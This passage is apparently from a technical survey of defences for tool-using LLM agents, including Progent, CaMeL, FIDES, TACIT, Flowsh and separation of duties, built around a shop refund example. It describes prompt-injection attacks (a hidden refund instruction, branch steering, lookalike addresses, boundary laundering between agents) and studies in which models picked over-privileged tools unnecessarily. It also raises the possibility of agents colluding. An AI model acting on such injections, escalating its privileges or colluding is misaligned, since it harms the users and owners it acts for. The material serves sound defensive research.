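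Browser agents have a similar problem, since permission to click allows any action a click can trigger. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the resulting web requests, where an action such as posting a comment is easier to recognise.

### Whether models choose the weaker tool

If owners can't list an agent's needs, they could grant it more privileges than necessary and rely on the model to choose the least powerful tool that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six could complete the task. Six of the eleven models tested used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2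 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Temporary errors that had nothing to do with permissions, such as a lost connection, made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in another 35 it switched to one after two lower-privilege tools had failed with such errors.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios with a privilege level and cost in each tool's description. This reduced unnecessary use of higher-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, though most models mainly delayed switching to those tools until weaker ones had failed. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) used training instead, which reduced excess-authority events by 6.99 points in a test of 400 tasks. Newer models may do better, but these experiments involved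 no attacker, and both papers recommend using their methods alongside enforcement.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Ten refunds of 95 euros each stay under the shop's limit of 100 euros per refund but add up to 950 euros. A gate that checks calls one at a time will allow them all, so the shop needs a runtime monitor that tracks the total refunded.

Combinations of access can be just as dangerous. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a session should not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to send data out or change something. Parkinson and colleagues propose enforcing the rule even after the agent gives up a permission, because private data it has read may still be in its context.

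In their design, the agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills. Each borrowed permission has a weight w, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Ignoring a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost = (sum of the weights w) / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. If the session has one of the three elements, the divisor makes every borrowed permission cost 1.5 times as much. With two, it costs three times as much, and the system refuses the third at any price.

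In a simulated attack, an injected instruction made an agent request access to private repositories one after another. The agent gained access to eight before it used up its budget, which limits how long it can hold extra permissions, and the system withdrew access to them all. The system refused both of the agent's attempts to publish the repositories' contents, one before the withdrawal and one after. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the design, so the simulation doesn't show how well it would work in practice. They also note that limiting how long an agent holds extra permissions may not prevent harm, since a leak can take seconds.

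The shop's refund agent would break the Rule of Two on almost every ticket because it reads a stranger's email, looks at purchase records and then sends a letter or a payment. The shop would have to approve exceptions or divide the work between components.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured the effects of banning certain combinations of permissions, using a dataset of 600 tasks at a fictional company. With no other restrictions except each department's overall limits, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the permissions in three departments, weighted by risk, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans should apply while a task runs and use more finely divided permissions.

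### Progent

Another approach is to have a model write a new policy for each task and let ordinary software enforce it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed a widely studied version. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments, and can specify what happens when it blocks a call. For Ana's ticket, a policy might include:

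- allow `read_order` when `order == 4417`
- allow `request_payment` when `order == 4417` and `amount <= 40`
- forbid `write_to_customer` when `attachments.length > 0`

When the agent proposes a call, the software checks it against the rules for that tool without using a model. It checks the forbidding rules first and blocks the call if one matches. It then checks the allowing rules and blocks the call if none matches. After blocking a call, it can stop the run, ask the user or return an error to the model, as AgentSpec can.

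A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, it decides whether the call might justify a change to the policy, without seeing the result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′, to replace the current one, P. A solver then searches for a call that P′ allows and P forbids. If there is none, then

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. The new policy is a narrowing and takes effect immediately. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

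Lowering the payment limit from 100 euros to 40 is a narrowing, because every payment of at most 40 euros was already allowed. If the same update also adds another customer's order, it is an expansion. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. It does not ensure that the first policy was right or that the person approving an expansion understands it.

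### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and team messages while some tool results contain injected instructions. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's policy. When the initial policy stayed fixed for the whole task, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. On the ASB benchmark, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

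Shi and colleagues found that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. *Trident* later tested Progent with four other models and found that task completion fell with three of them. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, with task completion measured without attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, Progent |
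|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 34.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.0% | 69.1% | 32.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.8% | 85.6% | 16.2% | 2.2% |

The benchmark has 97 tasks, and each model attempted them once, so the largest loss is seven tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these attacks without Progent, so adding Progent only reduced the number of tasks it completed, by three. These were standard attacks, though, and stronger injections exist.

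In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. One likely reason is that few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to discover new steps. According to *Trident*, only 20 of the 97 tasks have plans that depend on the data. In 43 of the 45 tasks in *Trident*'s own benchmark, ReplanInject, the untrusted content determines part of the plan.

### When the policy writer reads untrusted text

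On ReplanInject, attacks succeeded in 12.9% to 68.1% of runs without a defence, depending on the model, and in 7.0% to 41.8% with Progent when the researchers approved every policy update. The model that updates Progent's policy reads tool results, including any instructions an attacker has put there. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had already warned that such instructions could loosen the policy.

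Human approval doesn't fully solve this. *Trident* also calculated the results for an ideal user who rejects every request that names the attacker's target, such as a bank account. Between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks would still have succeeded, because the harmful call ran without such a request. This could happen if an earlier update had allowed payments to any account.

*Trident* proposes giving the policy-writing model the user's request, the administrator's fixed rules and the tool definitions, but no tool results. The model can't write permissions for details that are still unknown, so it chooses from templates that the administrator has prepared. One template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account from a supplier record on file. Ordinary software fills in the account after a lookup in those records. The caterer's email can influence which approved supplier gets the money,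 but it can't add a new bank account.

With this design, attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs when the researchers approved every request, and in none when the ideal user reviewed them. Under attack, agents completed 54% to 74% of tasks, compared with 34% to 69% for Progent. The design also keeps raw untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions, which may explain part of the improvement.

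The extra protection reduced ordinary performance. Without attacks, GPT-4.1 completed 68.0% of AgentDojo tasks with *Trident*, 76.3% with Progent and 82.5% with no defence. On ReplanInject, *Trident* also cost 3.8 times as much to run as Progent with the same model.

### When the policy writer makes a mistake

A model can write a bad policy even when no one is attacking it. Noyan had two models predict which of 15 permissions each task needed and tested them on 100 tasks they had not seen. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out a necessary permission in 11 tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained for this job, left out a necessary permission in 21 tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23.

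Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for letting a system block tasks in a real company. The system should leave out a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needs) should average at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Requiring more confidence before granting a permission reduced the number of unneeded permissions but blocked more work.

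The predictions were still useful. Limits by department removed 27.9% of permissions, weighted by risk, compared with giving every agent all 15. Adding the smaller model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but the removed permissions included some the model should have granted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging least-privilege systems by their false denials and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

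Training may reduce both kinds of error. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a model divided a land survey task among several agents and decided what each could read. It gave one agent a whole folder of legal documents and three tools before training, but only one file and one tool after. The trained model completed all five runs and the untrained model completed four, but there were too few runs to establish a difference in task completion.

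Refunds are a poor case for a model-written policy. Progent and *Trident* assume the user's request is trustworthy, but the shop's agent gets its request from a customer who may be lying. If a model wrote permissions from that customer's email, a dishonest customer could ask for broader ones. The shop also doesn't need a new policy for each ticket, because refund permissions differ only in the customer, the order and the amount, which ordinary code can fill in from the database. Model-written policies are more useful for a general assistant, whose owner gives it a different job each time and can't write every policy by hand.

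## Confused deputies, privilege separation and control of data flow

Even with carefully trimmed permissions, the shop's refund agent still needs permission to pay. A customer's email can't add to that permission, but it can influence how the agent uses it. A program with legitimate authority is called a confused deputy when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

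The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

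Hardy could not trace the problem to any one line of code. The compiler couldn't reject every file in its own directory, because a customer might have a good reason to write there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added another. The engineers then let the compiler choose explicitly between its own authority and the customer's. Some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and at one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

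Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. The refund agent has the same structure, since the shop supplies the authority to pay and a stranger's email can supply the account number. The agent is probably harder to fix, because the compiler took the customer's file name in one known place, while a language model may treat any sentence in an email as a request.

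### Access lists and capabilities

An access list records who may use an object. A program asks for the object by name, and the system checks whether that program is on the list. Anyone can write down a name, so a customer who has no right to change a file can give its name to the compiler, which then changes the file using its own permission.

A capability combines an object's name and the permission to use it in one unforgeable reference, and any program that holds the reference may use the object. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

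The shop could likewise replace a general payment tool with a capability that refunds up to 40 euros to the card that paid for order 4417. A payment token limited to that order works similarly. A thief could then not redirect the refund by putting an account number in an email, because the tool has no field for it. But if the agent handles Ana's and Ben's refunds in one session, it holds a capability for each, and text in Ana's email might cause the model to use Ben's. To prevent this, the shop has to divide the work or track which text influenced which request.

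### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Privilege separation means splitting a program so that the part handling untrusted input has no sensitive permissions. Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described the classic example, OpenSSH, in 2003. OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needed administrator rights to check passwords and start sessions for different users, so a bug in the code that read strangers' messages could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

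Privilege separation splits the server into two processes. A small one, the monitor, keeps the administrator rights. The other handles network traffic, has no special rights and can access only an empty directory. To check a password, the network process sends the monitor one of a few fixed requests, and the monitor rejects any request that doesn't fit the current stage of the login. An attacker who takes over the network process can do little more than send those requests.

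An agent developer can make a similar split by giving the emails to one model and the tools to another. But if the model that reads the emails sends a written summary to the model that has the tools, the summary can contain an injected instruction. OpenSSH's monitor doesn't have this problem with passwords, because it compares a password with a stored value and never follows instructions inside it.

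### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where data with that label may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Dorothy Denning, who in 1976 arranged such labels in a lattice. In a lattice, some labels are more restrictive than others, and any two have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that still respects both. If software computes z from x and y, then

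ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

Two labels, trusted and untrusted, are enough for integrity. Their join is untrusted, so a letter based on the shop's records and a stranger's email counts as untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If Ana and the shop's staff may read her order, and the staff and a supplier may read a price list, only the staff may read a document that draws on both.

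*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies two rules to agents. An agent may take a consequential action only if the action and its arguments carry a trusted label, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. In an ordinary agent loop, the model's context holds everything the agent has read, so a single email makes every later request untrusted. When the researchers enforced policies based on these rules on such an agent, the average share of tasks it completed across the AgentDojo benchmark's four areas fell from 84% to 42%. To be useful under these rules, an agent has to work with untrusted data without showing it to the planning model.

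### Two models, one without tools

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's privileges between two models. As Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a privileged model receives the user's instructions and can request tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$VAR`. If the answer is an address, the privileged model can ask for a letter to be sent to `$VAR`, and the software fills in the address without showing it to that model.

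This pattern keeps injected instructions away from the model that chooses actions. An attacker can still choose the address, because the pattern doesn't check where `$VAR` came from.

### CaMeL on a fraudulent refund

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds that check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a thief has taken over Ana's mailbox. He emails the shop that the kettle from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the refund to be paid into a new bank account. He also hides a line in the email telling the agent to refund all of Ana's other orders. The shop's software matches the email to the order and sends the agent a fixed request: "If the customer reports damage, refund order 4417 as she asks."

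The planning model sees this request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = read_email(ticket)
order = read_order(4417)
if ask(email, "Does she report damage?", yes_or_no):
    account = ask(email, "Where should the money go?", account_number)
    pay(account, order.price)
```

The rest happens outside the planning model:

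1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. The price comes from the order database, and the email comes from a stranger.
2. At each `ask`, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools, and stores the answer. The hidden line may corrupt an answer, but it can't cause other refunds, because the program contains no call that would make them.
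3. The account number inherits the email's untrusted origin.
4. Before the call to `pay`, the interpreter runs the shop's policy, a function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their recorded origins. The policy requires the payee to come from the order database, so the interpreter refuses the payment.

If the planning model had written `order.card` instead of `account`, the interpreter would have allowed the payment, and the money would have gone back to Ana's card.

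CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for the recorded origins and readers. They are closer to Denning's labels than to Hardy's capabilities, since they describe a value's history and don't themselves give access to anything.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues' original paper reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes CaMeL's results by area. With o4-mini at high reasoning effort, CaMeL completed 62.5% of banking tasks and 81.4% of office tasks, and one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of travel tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 64% of the travel tasks in Odersky and colleagues' own system, so the tasks themselves probably don't explain the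 low score.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, running every agent under CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better models seem to write better programs, but they still complete considerably fewer tasks under CaMeL.

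CaMeL also requires developers to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model must write code to process that output before seeing any of it. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter or rewrite prompts, because a task may involve writing a program, correcting its errors and calling the second model repeatedly.

The measured benefit varies too. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, with no defense in place, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 trials against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL could not improve GPT-5.5's security on that benchmark. The researchers caution that this result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attackers in a large competition found successful injections against every frontier model tested.

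### FIDES hides only what it must

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each part with the label of the model's current context. It replaces a part with a variable only if showing that part to the model would make the context less trusted. The model might see an email's date but only a variable in place of its body. The model can then pass the variable to another tool, query a second model about the contents, or read the contents itself. Reading them lowers the trust label of the context, which restricts what the agent may do next.

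FIDES can also include a value's type in its label. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, while free text can contain instructions. A policy can therefore let an untrusted yes or no influence an action but reject untrusted text. For example, when an agent checks emails for a meeting request, the planning model first learns only whether there is one. A second model then extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar.

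The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. These runs did not use the restriction on answer types.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary loop with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

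FIDES recovered some of the work that strict policies had blocked, except on travel tasks, where the policies already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its average lead over an ordinary agent under the same policies rose from 8 to 16 points.

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. Those 21 succeeded because the model could still reveal the contents of a hidden variable and follow the instructions in it. No attacks succeeded with the policies on. The researchers had marked every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, so this result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right. A company labelling its own data would have to guess which fields an attacker can reach.

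### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting an agent so that, once it has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action. Two of their six patterns are Willison's pair of models and the extension of it to whole programs, as in CaMeL. The other four are simpler:

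- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns something small, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can then corrupt only the answer about itself.
- **Context minimisation:** the software deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose.

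Context minimisation is useful when the user may be the attacker. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the software removes the message before the model writes the quote. Similarly, a refund agent could write its letters from the recorded decision instead of the customer's email.

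### A false value in a permitted field

CaMeL prevents untrusted data from adding new calls to the plan, a property known as control-flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that untrusted data can still supply false arguments and false answers to the questions that determine which branch the plan takes. In the paper's "branch steering" attack, malicious content makes the program take a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. In the shop example, the thief reports damage that never happened. The second model correctly answers that the email reports damage, so the program proceeds to the payment.

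Restricting the form of an answer doesn't stop a false answer that has the right form. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests this with lookalike email addresses, such as one with a misspelled company domain, so that a report goes to the attacker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes malicious data as a separate kind of attack from malicious instructions, and gives false values for financial parameters as an example.

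A policy that checks where data came from can catch a lookalike address only if it covers the address field. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which formalizes agents like CaMeL, the second model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, but the agent still sends the message because the policy covers only the subject and body.

CaMeL's interpreter can also label data incorrectly, a flaw that the LLMbda researchers found and Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program sets a refund to 40 euros, then lowers it to 20 if the customer admits in the email to having used the kettle. If the customer doesn't, the program skips the reduction, and the amount may keep its trusted label even though the email determined it.

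The shop still has to rely on the email to determine whether the kettle was broken, but it can take only a yes-or-no answer from the email and get the amount and the card from the order database. A false claim then costs the shop at most 40 euros, and the money goes to Ana, so a thief gains nothing by taking over her mailbox.

This solution needs a `pay` tool with a payee to check. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings. An agent that operates a computer by clicking doesn't have such tools.

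### Tasks whose next step depends on the data

Like a fixed graph, a program written in advance may omit a step that turns out to matter. Peters-Gill and colleagues examined the tasks that failed under CaMeL and found that most failed because the planning model had fixed the program before seeing the data. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

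Costa and colleagues classify over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on the data, compared with only 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. An average over the benchmark is therefore of little use for judging an agent that mostly follows up on messages. In many banking tasks, the agent is asked to read an untrusted file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payments by design.

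### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL finds a forbidden payment only when the program reaches it, possibly after a long series of model calls. *CaMeLoT* checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a state machine and marks each value with its origin. A model checker, which examines every path through the state machine, then tests the program against rules written in temporal logic. One rule forbids sending money on any path if the recipient or the amount comes from a tainted source.

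*CaMeLoT* could reject the thief's refund plan before any tool ran. It would return the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model could then replace `account` with `order.card`. It can also check liveness, for example that every path that opens a ticket eventually closes it. Because it assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, it may reject some safe plans. It also can't detect a false value, because it checks the plan before any values exist. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore keep CaMeL's checks during the run.

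ACE, a 2025 design for assistants that use third-party apps, writes an abstract plan using only trusted information, then chooses installed apps to carry it out. A malicious app's description therefore can't shape the plan.

### Tracked capabilities

Odersky and colleagues return to capabilities in Hardy's sense and have a compiler check how programs use them. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala 3. Each function's type lists the capabilities it can use, such as access to a folder or the network. A function whose type lists none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write a file or send a message.

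TACIT puts confidential data in a sealed container and lets the agent apply only pure functions to the contents. The agent can write a program that computes the length of a secret document, but a program that copies the document into an ordinary file won't compile. The length is also sealed, so if the agent prints it, the user sees the number and the agent sees asterisks. If a task requires reading the document, a second, trusted model can process it and return a sealed answer.

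The tests used a software project containing passwords and other secrets, with 131 trials per model. Some trials contained injected instructions, and in others the user asked for the secrets directly. With sealed containers, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything. Without them, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Having models write typed programs instead of making normal tool calls did little harm to their performance on ordinary tasks. Three models' completion rates on customer-service tasks rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, while MiniMax M2.5 solved fewer programming problems (41.7% compared with 43.3%).

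TACIT keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the agent can read a result and change its plan. This suits data-dependent tasks better than a program fixed in advance, but it gives up some of CaMeL's protection. Untrusted text can still influence how the agent uses the capabilities it holds. For example, it could lead an agent with the capability to refund order 4417 to issue that refund. Odersky and colleagues also exclude wrong answers, timing leaks and the behaviour of outside programs from their guarantee.

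### Labels for shell commands

Outside programs are the main problem for coding agents. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks the effects of a shell command instead of checking its text. It runs each command in a sandbox, observes which files and servers the command reads, and combines the labels of those sources. It holds changes to files in a separate layer until it has checked them. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. Labels stay attached to saved files, so an untrusted download is still untrusted in later sessions.

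The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh reduced approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on 17 office tasks and 22.5 on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its completion rate was lower by 7.9 percentage points on the office tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. In a separate test with no approvals, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

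### Losing the label between agents

Labels protect a system only while they stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running under CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had a second model summarise it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

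The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its written request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. That agent's planning model read the injected instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if even one tool returns untrusted data.

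Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which the model can pass to tools but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and variables keep a record of their origins when they pass between agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average beyond the loss from CaMeL alone, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

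## Separation of duties between agents

Labels can show that a refund claim came from a stranger's email, but not whether the kettle broke. Companies have long involved a second person in decisions that one person could get wrong or abuse. Separation of duties assigns different steps of a sensitive operation to different parties, so that none can complete it alone. In the shop, the clerk who proposes a 150-euro refund can't also approve it.

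Computer security took separation of duties from accounting. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) reviews its history, including the commercial security model that David Clark and David Wilson proposed in 1987. Clark and Wilson wanted a company's records to match the real things they describe. They divided each process into steps and gave each step to a different person. They also suggested choosing these people at random, so that two people planning a fraud could carry it out only if they happened to be assigned to the same case.

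Separation of duties is control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. According to Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, an organisation must document which duties need separating and set access permissions to match. The control is meant to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion" (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 AC-5*), so it offers less protection against people who cooperate. Staff who manage access permissions should not also manage the audit log. NIST also advises organisations to consider all their systems together, since one person might control different steps of the same operation in two systems.

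### Static and dynamic separation

In static separation, the roles are fixed. If U(r) is the set of people who may ever act in role r, the rule is

U(proposer) ∩ U(approver) = ∅.

Simon and Zurko consider this too rigid for most organisations, because people often have good reasons to work in both roles. Dynamic separation looks at each case instead. If p(s, c) is the person who performs step s on case c, then

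p(s, c) ≠ p(s′, c) for any two different steps s and s′.

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) shows how software can enforce this separation. In its example, a clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. The voucher's record stores the name of whoever performs each step. If Tom prepared the voucher and Dick approved it, the system blocks Tom from issuing the cheque, but Tom can still issue cheques for other people's vouchers. A supervisor can stand in for an absent clerk, but can't then approve the same voucher. Sandhu would also stop Dick from approving cheques on an account he opened.

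Simon and Zurko list several variants, which differ in how much they allow.

| Variant | Rule | What Tom may do in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may hold both roles | Propose refunds, but never approve one |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody may use both roles at the same time | Propose in the morning and approve in the afternoon |
| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same object | Approve any refund on an order he hasn't handled |
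| Operational | Nobody's roles may cover a whole task | Propose and approve, but never pay |
| History-based | Nobody may perform a whole task on the same object | Perform any step, but not every step for one order |

Under the simple dynamic rule, Tom could propose a refund in the morning and approve it in the afternoon. The history-based rule would also allow this, as long as somebody else made the payment. The object-based rule, like Sandhu's, prevents it.

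### Two controls with similar names

Privilege separation divides a program. OpenSSH's two processes have different permissions, but they belong to the same server and have the same owner.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege requires two keys for access. One person can hold both keys, as when a customer logs in to a bank with a password and a code from their phone. *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) explains that once a mechanism needs two keys, its owner can make "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for them. Separation of privilege becomes separation of duties when different people hold the keys.

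### Why a second person helps

In Simon and Zurko's purchase-order example, an employee who can both create and approve orders can invent one and keep the money. If somebody else must approve the order, the employee needs an accomplice, who might refuse, demand a share or report the plan. The approver has different interests from the thief and is personally answerable for what they sign.

A second agent has much less reason than a second employee to refuse a refund. It has no use for a share of the money, but it also has no salary or reputation to protect. Only its training and instructions can lead it to refuse, and if the shop has told both agents to close tickets quickly, that instruction pushes both toward approval.

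The shop can't dismiss or sue an agent, so a person still has to answer for a refund even if the log records which agent approved it. That person can be hard to identify. Anita Srinivasan (2026) explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website that without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, an injured party can hardly establish which agent in a chain caused the harm.

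Two agents can also collude with almost no effort, since they can exchange messages in seconds and neither has to risk trusting the other. Even if they never plan to collude, a single email containing injected instructions can mislead both if both read it.

In 1990, when some companies were replacing the people who approved payments with programs, Sandhu recommended using three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque, with no programmer allowed to modify all three. Others had argued that a single program could do all three steps, provided that its programmer never used it in production. For the shop, Sandhu's recommendation would mean that whoever edits the refund agent's prompt can't also edit the approver's instructions or the payment rules. The duties would then be separated between people, who, unlike agents, have careers and reputations to lose.

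### Jing's planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a system that divides an agent's work on a computer between four roles:

- The **planner** drafts an action.
- The **policy gate** allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the request counts as refused.
- The **executor** checks the approval again and carries out the action.
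- The **auditor** reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is ordinary code. The whole implementation has 1,635 lines, plus a policy file with 17 rules, so a person can read all of it. The planner can submit a command as text or as a structured request. A structured request names an operation from a fixed list and gives its arguments separately, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command's text. Jing assumed that an attacker controlled everything the agent wrote but couldn't change the gate, its rules or the log.

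The benchmark has 313 cases. In 54, the agent does ordinary work, and in 74 it attempts something openly dangerous. Another 122 involve a dangerous action disguised to get past the gate, 31 involve tampering with or misusing an approval, and 32 test whether the system refuses to act when part of it is broken. Jing calculated attack success from the disguised actions, leaving out five that could not have run on any system.

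Jing compared eight variants, and the table shows the five that form the main sequence. Of the other three, one accepted only structured requests, and attacks succeeded against it in 4 of 18 cases. The remaining two were a historical control and an intermediate version.

| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
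| Full design with four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design, with the executor rechecking files | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with file checks and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for all of the last drop. The steps leading up to the full design changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dividing the work into roles. It is good evidence for taking the decision away from the model and confining what the executor can do, but weaker evidence for using several agents, since the gate isn't an agent.

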